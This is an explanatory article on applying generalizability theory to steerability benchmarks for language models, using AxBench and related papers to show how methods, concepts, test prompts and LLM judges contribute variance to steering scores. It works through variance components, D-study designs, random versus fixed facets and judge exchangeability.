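# Decomposing variance in steerability benchmarks with generalizability theory

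## What a steering score contains and what generalizability theory does with it

A steerability benchmark tests how well people can make a language model show a chosen behaviour, called the *concept*. The concept might be a cheerful tone, a topic to bring up, or something as narrow as C++ syntax. A researcher applies a *steering method*, which is a procedure meant to produce the concept, then gives the model a batch of ordinary requests, called *test prompts*, and scores the replies. Most comparisons end in one number per method, and readers assume the method with the higher number is better.

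A steering score depends on the steering method, the concepts and test prompts in the benchmark, and who or what did the scoring. Essay exams have the same problem, because a mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. Generalizability theory is the branch of educational measurement that developed to address this problem. Researchers use it to split the variation in a set of scores into parts, one for each source. They then use the sizes of those parts to work out how many questions and examiners (or concepts and judges) they need for a reliable comparison.

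### Three kinds of steering method

People steer language models by prompting, by changing the model's internal activations, or by fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested all three approaches on one benchmark and printed several methods' replies to the same request. The concept in that example is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and the test prompt asks for an explanation of natural selection and its part in evolution. A well-steered model should explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiment.

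Prompting puts a *steering prompt* in front of the test prompt. Wu and colleagues had a second language model write the steering prompt, which was meant to make the tested model bring in the concept even where it seems out of place. For the concept of enjoyable experiences, the prompt was four sentences long and included the advice that a question about the weather could lead to the joy of a sunny day. With this prompt, Gemma-2-9B, the open Google model being tested, compared natural selection to an artist chiselling away at a sculpture.

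Activation-based methods leave the text alone and intervene in the computation. A language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token (a word or a piece of one) has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Researchers can read these numbers out, and can also alter them while the model writes. The usual alteration is to add a fixed vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $w$ is a direction that represents the concept, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ by multiplying the *steering factor* by the largest activation of $w$ on a reference set of texts.

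The simplest way to compute $w$ is difference-in-means, or DiffMean, which takes the average activation over texts that express the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not. Most of the other methods also add $w$ to the activations but compute it differently. Principal component analysis takes the direction along which the concept's activations vary most, and linear artificial tomography does the same with differences between random pairs of activations. A linear probe is a classifier for the concept, and its weights can serve as $w$. A supervised steering vector is trained directly so that adding it makes a set of example replies more probable. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, combines the last two methods in one direction used both to detect the concept and to produce it.

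A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to break a model's activations down into thousands of directions. A language model then writes a short description of each direction, and anyone who wants to steer looks for a description that matches their goal.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on replies that express the concept (72 per concept in AxBench). Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, while LoRA trains only small added matrices. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, so it could also be counted among the activation-based methods, though Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning.

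### How one AxBench score comes about

Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each setting from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE descriptions written mostly by language models. For each concept, they sampled ten test prompts from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user instructions. For activation-based methods, they generated a reply to each prompt at 14 steering factors, or 140 replies per concept. They used five of the prompts to pick the factor with the best score, then took the result at that factor from the other five, the test half. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to pick, so for those methods they scored one randomly chosen generation on the test half.

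An *LLM judge*, a language model that does the scoring, rates each reply three times under separate instructions, once for whether the concept is clearly present ($c$), once for whether the reply is on the topic of the test prompt ($i$), and once for whether it is fluent ($f$). Each time, the judge writes a short explanation and then gives a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The three ratings are combined into a harmonic mean, $3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)$, which is zero if any of them is zero.

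Wu and colleagues printed the ratings for their natural-selection replies. The last column below applies the harmonic mean to them.

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE direction, factor 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, factor 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, factor 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ReFT-r1, factor 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
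| Supervised steering vector, factor 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE reply describes natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees, and it gets the same score as a ReFT-r1 reply about colourful birds in a meadow because the scale is coarse. ReFT-r1's drop from 1.2 to 0 when the factor rises from 1.0 to 1.2 is more striking.

The printed ratings for that last ReFT-r1 reply also look wrong. The text is entirely about picnics and laughter and never gets to natural selection, yet it has a 0 for concept and a 2 for instruction, the same ratings as the reply at factor 0.2. A copying error in the appendix seems more likely than a judge's error. The harmonic mean would still be zero if the two ratings were swapped, so the mistake would not show in the composite score.

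Averaging does the rest. The mean over five test prompts is the method's score on the concept, and the mean over 500 concepts is its score in one setting. Some 2,500 replies and 7,500 ratings therefore lie behind each entry in the results for most methods. There are four settings, two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma-2, and a final average runs across them. (Prompting came out first, ahead of fine-tuning and of every activation-based method.)

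### Where another choice would have changed the number

At each step Wu and colleagues had to settle something that another careful team could have settled differently.

| Step | Choice in AxBench | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written SAE descriptions | Behaviours that users or safety researchers care about |
| Specification level | A short description of what to express | How to express it, or which exact words to use |
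| Training examples | 144 per concept, with the positive replies by GPT-4o mini | Human texts, another model's texts, more or fewer of them |
| Training settings | Tuned on ten concepts; for the methods that also detect concepts, by detection accuracy | Tuned by steering score |
| Base model and layer | Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B, two layers each | Another model family, other layers |
| Steering prompt | One, by a language model | One by a person, or the best of several |
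| Form of intervention | Adding a vector | Holding a direction at a set value |
| Steering factor | Best of 14, separately for each concept | One factor for all concepts |
| Test prompts | Ten general requests per concept, five of them for the score | More requests, longer conversations |
| Text generation | Temperature 1.0, up to 128 tokens, no repetition penalty | Longer replies, a penalty, several samples per request |
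| LLM judge | GPT-4o mini at temperature 1.0 | Another model, several models, people |
| Judge instruction | Three separate questions, explanation before rating | One overall question, other wording |
| Scale and composite | 0 to 2, harmonic mean | A finer scale, an arithmetic mean |
| Summary | Mean over concepts | Median, or share of concepts won |

For a few rows, Wu and colleagues reported results for the alternative. Clamping, which holds an SAE direction at a set value and is common in Anthropic's work, cut the average SAE score from 0.165 to 0.088. Taking the SAE's maximum activation from a different source lowered it only to 0.152, and most of the comparisons were not significant. When they replaced the three judge instructions with one overall instruction, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the reply followed the request. They also found that the text generation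 method can raise or lower scores. Other steering papers often add a penalty for repeated words, which Wu and colleagues left out because it isn't typical of ordinary use, so scores for the same method in two papers may not be comparable.

Their results also include an accidental test of how much an average shifts when the method and model stay the same. Prompting does not touch any layer, but its average on the 2B model was 0.698 in the layer-10 setting and 0.731 in the layer-20 setting. For prompting, the two settings differed only in the list of 500 concepts, the test prompts that went with them, and the randomness of the model and judge. The shift of 0.033 is small beside the gap between prompting and DiffMean, but it is larger than the gap between prompting and LoReFT in either setting (0.003 and 0.009). We can't tell from averages alone whether such a small gap means anything, because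 that depends on how large the other influences are.

### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach to measurement error, divides an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$, so that $X = T + E$. The single term $E$ includes everything that makes a score differ on another occasion. A test's reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance.

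Methods of computing reliability differ in what they treat as error. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist whose 1951 "alpha" is still the most widely used reliability coefficient, found that each method gave a slightly different answer. Shavelson (2009), in *Lee J. Cronbach*, gives the example of a person who takes the same test twice and remembers an answer. The memory makes the two scores agree, so it is counted as part of the true score. It would not be if the person took two different versions of the test. According to Shavelson, soon after Cronbach and Goldine Gleser began writing a handbook of measurement, they decided that reliability, supposedly the familiar part, was too poorly understood to build on.

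The handbook led to a new theory. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser first published it in 1963, treating reliability as the question of how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. Cronbach and Gleser, with Nanda and Rajaratnam, gave the full treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the book's central argument that someone who makes a decision from a score rarely cares about the particular questions, tester or moment. Other questions and another tester would have done just as well. The ideal basis for the decision would be the person's average over all acceptable observations, and the actual score stands in for that average.

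The argument applies to steering almost unchanged. People want to know how well DiffMean steers in general, and the five Alpaca-Eval requests on which GPT-4o mini judged it in December 2024 are a sample.

In *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, Brennan (2021) explains that generalizability theory replaces two terms of classical test theory. It replaces the true score with a *universe score*, and the undifferentiated error term $E$ with several sources of error that an investigator can estimate separately using analysis of variance methods.

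### Three methods, four concepts

The table below illustrates these terms with invented scores on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The concepts are "enjoyable experiences" and three others that resemble entries in AxBench's lists.

| | Enjoyable experiences | Rental services | Academic papers | Mathematical roots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
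| Added vector | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Scores drop by 0.3 at each step down a column, whatever the concept, which is a method effect. They also drop by 0.2 at each step along a row, whatever the method, because some concepts are harder to work into a reply than others. This second drop is a concept effect. If these were the only effects, any single concept would be enough to rank the methods.

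Now take a second set of invented scores with exactly the same averages.

| | Enjoyable experiences | Rental services | Academic papers | Mathematical roots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Added vector | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The order of the methods reverses on enjoyable experiences, where the added vector scores highest and the steering prompt lowest. A benchmark with only that concept would have given the opposite result. This is an interaction between method and concept. The added vector averages 0.6, and enjoyable experiences is 0.3 easier than the average concept, so the two effects together predict a score of 0.9. The score in the table is 1.4, and the extra 0.5 is the interaction effect for that combination. Papers tend to print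 the "Average" column, and a reader who sees only that column cannot tell the two tables apart.

In real data, the surplus in a cell also contains luck, such as a favorable draw of test prompts or an odd rating from the judge. One score per cell is not enough to separate luck from interaction.

In generalizability theory, the three methods are the *object of measurement*, which is what the scores should distinguish. For Cronbach, the object was nearly always a person. In most AI benchmarks it is the language model, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI evaluation, treats it that way. The chapter's example of an interaction is a model that has memorised one particular question. In a steering benchmark, the language model is instead one of the conditions under which the methods are compared.

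The concepts form a *facet*, a set of conditions of the same kind. Test prompts and judges are facets too, and so are most other rows in the table of choices. A facet with a single condition is easy to overlook. AxBench has one LLM judge, so any bias it has towards one method's style would look the same in the scores as real merit in the method.

Methods and concepts in the small tables are *crossed*, which means every method is tested on every concept. One facet is *nested* in another when each of its conditions occurs in only one condition of the other. AxBench's test prompts are nested in concepts, since each concept gets its own draw of ten. The difference matters when comparing methods. Suppose the steering prompt were tested only on academic papers and mathematical roots, and the added vector only on enjoyable experiences and rental services. In the first table, where the steering prompt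 is always 0.6 ahead, the averages would be 1.0 and 0.8, so two thirds of the lead would disappear because the better method got the harder concepts. AxBench has a similar problem with full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues had the resources to run on only the first 20 concepts, but whose average they report in the same column as averages over 500.

A facet is *random* if its conditions stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. The 500 concepts in AxBench are surely random, since a concept such as rental services isn't of interest in itself. Judges could be treated as either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a simulated case in which three LLM judges rated 120 short texts under four wordings of the judge instruction. It reports the *generalizability coefficient*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when differences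 between the averaged scores mostly reflect real differences between the objects. The coefficient was 0.93 when the judges were treated as random, as three of many acceptable judges, and 0.98 when the same ratings were analyzed with the judges as fixed. The higher figure supports only a claim about the scores those three judges would give.

A method's *universe score* is its average over every condition the investigator accepts, meaning all the concepts, test prompts and judges that would have served as well as those in the benchmark. It differs from the truth about the method because it includes any bias that all acceptable judges share. If they all overrate wordy replies, a steering method that makes a model wordy has a higher universe score. Kishore built a bonus for long texts into the simulated LLM ratings, at 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. The coefficients and the agreement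 with human raters stayed high because all three judges gave the bonus, which made it part of the universe score.

A *variance component* is the amount of variance in single scores that comes from one source. Each main effect and each interaction has a component, and a residual component covers the remaining variance. The interaction component is zero in the first small table and the largest of the three in the second, although the averages are the same in both.

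### What a G-study and a D-study deliver

A *G-study* (G for generalizability) is a study that someone runs to estimate the variance components. It needs the scores from individual cells, with at least two conditions of every facet whose influence is in question. The result is a short list of numbers. Brennan (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a teaching text that first appeared in 1992, uses an invented writing test in which each student answers several essay questions and several raters mark every answer:

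| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 |
| Essay questions | 0.06 |
| Raters | 0.02 |
| Students × questions | 0.15 |
| Students × raters | 0.04 |
| Questions × raters | 0.00 |
| Residual | 0.12 |

Questions differ in difficulty more than raters differ in severity (0.06 against 0.02). Neither difference affects the ranking of students, because every student faces the same questions and raters. Interactions with students do affect it, and the order of the students changes nearly four times as much from question to question as from rater to rater. A steerability benchmark ought to come with the same list, with methods in place of students, concepts in place of essay questions, and LLM judges in place of raters.

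A *D-study* (D for decision) uses those components to predict how reliable other designs would be, without collecting new data. With Brennan's figures, one question and one rater give a generalizability coefficient of about 0.45, and three questions and two raters give 0.74. Adding more questions would keep raising the coefficient, but going beyond three raters would add little. A benchmark designer with a fixed budget can compare hundreds of combinations of questions and raters before generating any replies.

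The facet that most needs extra sampling varies from study to study. Shavelson describes a large study of military job performance in the 1980s, in which retired servicemen watched mechanics and infantrymen carry out samples of their work. The judges hardly disagreed, although that had been the worry beforehand. The choice of tasks affected the scores much more, so the sensible design was one well-trained judge and many tasks. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study in which two interviewers spoke to each of 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The raters ordered the survivors fairly consistently, with a survivor-by-rater variance component of 0.27. But the survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82, almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences between survivors. With one interviewer and one rater, the coefficient was 0.33, and using two of each raised it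 only to 0.56.

Kishore's simulation shows a similar pattern for LLM judges. Repeated runs of one judge under one instruction agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard index of agreement. Yet the coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 once other judges and wordings of the instruction counted as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same judge raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

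## Deciding what is being measured and how far the claim should reach

Kishore's coefficients describe how well LLM ratings distinguish between 120 short texts. Someone who wanted to know which of the three judges was strictest could use the same ratings but would need a different coefficient. An investigator therefore has to name the object of measurement before estimating reliability, and say which conditions the result should hold over. The data don't determine either choice, because both depend on what the investigator wants to claim.

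### One data set, several objects

Johnson (2008), in *The versatility of generalizability theory*, works through a case from a Scottish school survey. In 2005, 628 pupils at the end of primary school answered the same 18 numeracy questions. The variance components were 0.030 for pupils, 0.025 for questions, and 0.147 for the interaction between them together with the residual. A pupil's average covers 18 questions, so the generalizability coefficient for ranking pupils is

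$$\frac{0.030}{0.030 + 0.147/18} = 0.79$$

A question's average covers 628 pupils, so the coefficient for ranking questions by difficulty is

$$\frac{0.025}{0.025 + 0.147/628} = 0.99$$

The test's reliability is just below the conventional minimum of 0.8 for ranking pupils, but almost perfect for ranking questions.

Jean Cardinet and colleagues worked out the general rule, the principle of symmetry, in the 1970s. As Shavelson and Webb report it, an investigator can choose any facet of a crossed design as the object of study and apply the same operations to it. Cardinet's group split a study into four stages. The investigator collects the scores, estimates the variance components, decides which facet is the object and which facets are sources of error, and then runs the D-study. Because the object is chosen only after the variance components are estimated, people with different questions can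 use the same G-study.

For a steering benchmark, at least four objects make sense.

| Object of measurement | Question | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Steering method | Which method should we use? | Concepts, test prompts or judges that favor one method |
| Base model | Which model is easiest to steer? | Methods or concepts that happen to suit one model |
| Concept | Which behaviors are hard to produce? | Methods that do unusually well or badly on one concept |
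| Single reply | Does this text deserve its score? | Judges and judge instructions that disagree about the text |

AxBench is as lopsided as the Scottish test, with 500 concepts and about a dozen methods. The method-by-concept interaction variance is divided by 500 when methods are the object of measurement and by about 12 when concepts are. Unless concepts differ far more than methods do, AxBench will rank methods much more reliably than concepts.

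Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, criticizes earlier work for taking the item (the text being judged) as the object of measurement, and so answering a question about annotation quality. The paper instead takes the system as the object, using LLM judges to score the output of 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations). The choice matters if, for example, one judge overrates long replies and steering method A makes a model wordy. With the reply as object, this bias appears as disagreement about particular texts, mixed in with every other reason two judges might disagree. The bias gets its own component, the method-by-judge interaction, when the method is the object. Collecting more replies won't reduce that component, because every new reply from A gets the same bonus.

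Anand criticizes Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, but the criticism seems only half right. Messing's safety analysis used three LLM judges and 141 replies from four models. It estimated the average over all the replies and counted differences between replies as error. Johnson also covers this case. Estimating the mean attainment of a population doesn't involve distinguishing its members, so the relevant figure is a standard error and none of the reliability coefficients applies. Still, Messing pooled the four models' replies, so a judge's bias towards one model would be included in the item-by-judge component, which was 16.7% of the variance. Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not capture interactions between judges and the systems under test, which are needed to compare steering methods safely.

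### What "steerability" refers to

The word "steerability" doesn't settle the object either. In AxBench it is a property of a method, namely how well the method produces a concept. Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, use it for a property of the base model: how far prompting can shift the model's profile of behavior from its starting point. These can come apart. A model that is cheerful by default has little room to become more so, and would look hard to steer towards cheerfulness even if every reply was as cheerful as the user wanted. (Other researchers use the slope of the curve that relates a behavior to the steering factor.)

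Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, also measure the model, but by how far its output is from a goal. They asked models to rewrite texts and placed each text in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety, and length. Formulas score each dimension from 0 to 1. If the source text is at $z_0$, the user's goal at $z^*$ and the model's rewrite at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance $\lVert \hat z - z^* \rVert$.

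Chang and colleagues then split the error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, as a fraction of the change the user asked for. *Orthogonality* is the error at right angles to that direction, as a fraction of the change the model made. It measures side effects. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the rewrite went three quarters of the way. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did. This is close to the median orthogonality of 0.718 that they found for Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure.

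Steering methods can also be the object of measurement under this definition. Chang and colleagues tested several on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using only reading difficulty and formality. Lower values are better in every column.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Fine-tuned to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
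| Fine-tuned to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The model in the last row is by far the best at avoiding side effects and the worst at everything else. Some of the unmodified model's low orthogonality comes from returning the source text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests. A paper that reported only one of these columns could rank a different model first, even with the same replies.

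Chang and colleagues class AxBench's concept score as one-dimensional. This is slightly unfair to AxBench, which also rates relevance and fluency, but neither rating would reveal that a method had made every reply more formal or more flattering if the text stayed fluent and on topic. AxBench results can therefore support claims about getting the concept into a usable reply, but they give little evidence about what else changed.

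### Three claims from one benchmark

Once the object of measurement is clear, the wording of the claim determines most of the remaining choices in the analysis. Here are three claims a paper might make about method A after scoring it on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Claim | Universe of generalization | Random facets | Fixed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A beats B" | Similar concepts and requests, any competent judge | Concepts, test prompts, judges | A and B, the base model | Relative |
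| "A scores at least 3 out of 4" | The same, on this particular scale | Concepts, test prompts, judges | A, the base model, the rubric, the threshold | Absolute |
| "A works on the next user's request" | Requests that users will send, as those users would rate them | Requests, users, and concepts if users choose them | A, the base model, and the concept if the product has only one | Absolute, for a single reply |

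Why the errors differ is easiest to see with two facets, concepts and judges. Test prompts only add more terms of the same kind. The score of method $m$ on concept $c$ from judge $j$ is

$$X_{mcj} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_c + \nu_j + \nu_{mc} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{cj} + \nu_{mcj,e}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, each $\nu$ is the effect of the facets in its subscript, and $e$ marks the residual. For "A beats B", subtract B's average from A's. If both methods faced the same concepts and judges, then $\mu$, $\nu_c$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{cj}$ are the same in both averages and cancel. The terms that survive all have $m$ in them, and they make up the relative error variance:

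$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mcj,e}}{n_c n_j}$$

Here $n_c$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of concepts and judges.

This claim treats the base model as a fixed facet because most benchmarks include too few base models to represent language models in general. An investigator can average over a fixed facet or report each condition separately. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study of teachers that averaged over reading and mathematics lessons, although teachers behave quite differently in the two. A head teacher might want that average, but a mathematics adviser would not. Shavelson and Webb advise reporting both the average and the separate results, which would suit a benchmark with two or three base models.

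In "A scores at least 3 out of 4", there is no B to subtract. The concept and judge effects stay in, and the absolute error variance is

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_c}{n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cj}}{n_c n_j}$$

In the first of the earlier invented tables, the steering prompt scored 0.3 higher than fine-tuning on every concept. But a claim that the steering prompt scores at least 1.2 would have held on only two of the four concepts. The wording of the judge's instructions can also determine whether such a claim holds. In Kishore's simulation, the average rating of the same 120 texts ranged from 2.47 under one wording to 3.04 under another, so whether the average met a threshold of 3 would have depended on the wording.

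A version of the dependability coefficient exists for thresholds. With a threshold $\lambda$ and an average $\mu$ over all methods, it is

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_m + (\mu - \lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_m + (\mu - \lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The dependability index for a pass threshold rises as the threshold moves away from the average score, because clear cases are easy to decide. It can be high even when the methods do not differ at all. For a single pass-or-fail verdict, Shavelson and Webb think the chances of a false pass and a false fail are more useful, partly because one mistake may be more serious than the other. A developer who fears a false pass can require an observed score of, for example, 3.3 before claiming 3.

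The claim that A works on the next user's request is much harder to support than a claim about its average score. Averaging over 500 concepts makes A's mean precise, but the next user gets a single reply, and averaging doesn't reduce how far that reply may fall from the mean. Suppose method A scores 3 on 80% of requests and 4 on the rest, while method B scores 4 on 80% and 0 on the rest. Both average 3.2. With 500 independent replies, the standard error is about 0.02 for A and 0.07 for B, so either could support the claim of at least 3 on average. But B fails completely for one user in five. The share of replies that meet the threshold would show this, and papers that make claims about individual requests ought to report it.

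The average steering error also depends on the mix of requests. Chang and colleagues sampled goals evenly across their space, so "more formal but shorter" counted as much as "more formal and longer", which users ask for far more often. That is a sensible universe for finding a model's weak spots. For Llama-3.3-70B, the steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Users who mostly make the easier kind of request would see a lower average error than the even mix produces. If a company wants to steer its product towards only one concept, most of a 500-concept benchmark is irrelevant to its users, and AxBench has only five test prompts for that concept.

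### The dispute over random facets

All three claims treat concepts as random, which widens the margin of error. Researchers have argued about this since the 1960s. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits the point to Coleman (1964), though the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made it famous. Experimenters would show a few dozen words to a group of people and then run a statistical test that allowed for the choice of people but not the choice of words. A significant result applied only to those words, but the experimenters published conclusions about language in general.

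Benchmark designers can make the same mistake with concepts. Imagine that A leads B by 0.15 points on 10 concepts with 50 test prompts each. Let the method-by-concept component be 0.10 and the residual variance of a single score 0.50. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.50}{500}} \approx 0.045 \quad \text{(concepts fixed)}$$

$$\sqrt{2 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{10} + \frac{0.50}{500}\right)} \approx 0.148 \quad \text{(concepts random)}$$

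The lead is more than three standard errors in the first case and about one in the second. Ten times as many test prompts per concept would cut the first standard error to 0.014 but the second only to 0.142. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two replies. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one LLM judge and one judge instruction contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78% of the time, and coverage had worsened as the sample grew. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few researchers would trust a comparison of five highly variable subjects with five others, yet many accept equally small sets of stimuli.

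Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extended the argument from words to the tasks, settings and procedures of psychology experiments, whose conclusions are usually much broader than their statistical models allow. Daniël Lakens objected that psychologists state a hypothesis first and use data only to test it, so they aren't generalizing from a sample. Yarkoni rejects this defense in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. Even if the defense were right, it would be of little use to a steering benchmark. One concept could refute the hypothesis that prompting beats added vectors on every concept, but papers report averages over concepts, and most readers care about these averages because they estimate how the methods would do elsewhere.

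In a more practical reply, summarized by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers argued that experimenters often match their words across conditions or rotate them, which removes most of the bias that Clark worried about. Steering benchmarks go further when they test every method on the same concepts, which cancels differences in concept difficulty. But the method-by-concept interaction remains, and it produced the whole gap between 0.045 and 0.148 above.

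Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that experts pick test questions rather than sampling them at random. Random sampling requires a population that someone could in principle list, and no list of all possible test questions exists. She concluded that every facet in a measurement theory is fixed. AxBench comes close to meeting her standard because Wu and colleagues did have a list, the SAE descriptions on Neuronpedia. Random draws from that list represent the list, but the sampling can't establish whether they also represent the behaviors that users or safety researchers want. Loevinger's objection applies more strongly to LLM judges, since researchers choose them by price, reputation and availability.

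Shavelson and Webb answer Loevinger with an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Conditions are *exchangeable* if their scores have the same joint probability distribution in whatever order we list them. In practice, an investigator can reasonably treat a facet as random if other acceptable conditions could have replaced the observed ones without changing the results we would expect, even though nobody sampled the conditions at random.

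Exchangeability seems to me the right test, but deciding whether concepts meet it takes judgment, and sometimes they don't. If prompting is known to struggle with programming concepts, C++ syntax and rental services are not exchangeable. An investigator can still treat concepts as random within each genre and keep the genres fixed.

### Which prompts and judges are exchangeable

For judge instructions, exchangeability means that every wording measures the same thing. Messing requires variants to share the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. In Messing's test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, one of five prompt wordings broke this requirement by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the resulting answers were cut off before the model reached a choice, and Messing excluded that wording. The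 prompt-related share of the variance was 2.7% with the other four wordings, and would have been 70% if the fifth had been included and its cut-off answers marked wrong.

Kishore similarly treats a new order of descriptors or a different role for the judge ("you are an experienced examiner") as another wording of the same instrument, but an extra criterion as a change of instrument. Near-identical paraphrases make the scores look more stable than they are. Kishore suggests settling the rubric first, then varying only what should not matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects ratings.

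If the claim is about prompting in general, the benchmark needs several steering prompts per concept, written as a competent user might write them. Writing ten prompts and keeping the one that scores best is a different method, so the prompt it produces does not count as one of these. A fair comparison with that method would give the rival method a similar search.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat judges as fixed or random by default. Messing treats them as fixed, because people usually pick a judge on purpose and don't mean to generalize to others. Kishore allows either choice as long as the report says which. For a published comparison of steering methods, random is usually the better choice, because readers want to know whether one method beats another, and the next team will probably score its replies with a newer judge.

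A benchmark designer still has to decide which judges belong to the universe. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel, reached through a different provider. For MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, a single judge with unlimited questions could reach a generalizability coefficient of at most 0.600 with all nine judges included in the universe, and at most 0.798 without those three. Anand concludes that a reliability figure without a stated universe of judges is undetermined. Even the remaining six were not independent draws, because three came from one company and three from another, and judges from one company may share tendencies that a third company's judges lack. The designer can at least write down which judges are acceptable, and why, before looking at the scores.

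## Designing the G-study and estimating the variance components

The investigator samples from the lists of acceptable concepts, test prompts and judges, then collects scores. In the design that suits most steering benchmarks, every method is tested on the same prompts, each concept has its own test prompts, and every judge scores every reply. This design is written m × (p:c) × j, where methods (m) are crossed with test prompts nested in concepts (p:c), and judges (j) are crossed with everything. Five methods, 20 concepts, five test prompts per concept and two judges would require 500 replies and 1,000 ratings.

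Nesting is convenient and also improves precision. Twenty concepts with five test prompts each give 100 different prompts. If all the concepts shared the same five prompts, a method that happened to do well on one of those prompts would score higher on every concept.

### The score model and its errors

The score of method $m$ on test prompt $p$ of concept $c$ from judge $j$ is

$$X_{mcpj} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_c + \nu_{p:c} + \nu_j + \nu_{mc} + \nu_{mp:c} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{cj} + \nu_{pj:c} + \nu_{mcj} + \nu_{mpj:c,e}$$

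Each $\nu$ is an effect with mean zero and its own variance component. The table describes each effect and gives invented values on a scale of 0 to 2. The last two columns apply to the design with 20 concepts, five test prompts per concept and two judges.

| Component | Source of the variance | Value | Divisor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Real differences between methods | 0.040 | | |
| $mc$ | Methods that suit some concepts better than others | 0.060 | 20 | 0.00300 |
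| $mp{:}c$ | Methods that do unusually well or badly on one test prompt | 0.100 | 100 | 0.00100 |
| $mj$ | Judges who favor one method | 0.010 | 2 | 0.00500 |
| $mcj$ | Judges who favor one method on one concept | 0.010 | 40 | 0.00025 |
| $mpj{:}c,e$ | Everything else, including chance in a single rating | 0.120 | 200 | 0.00060 |
| $c$ | Concepts that are hard for every method | 0.050 | 20 | 0.00250 |
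| $p{:}c$ | Test prompts that are hard for every method | 0.030 | 100 | 0.00030 |
| $j$ | Judges who are strict with every method | 0.020 | 2 | 0.01000 |
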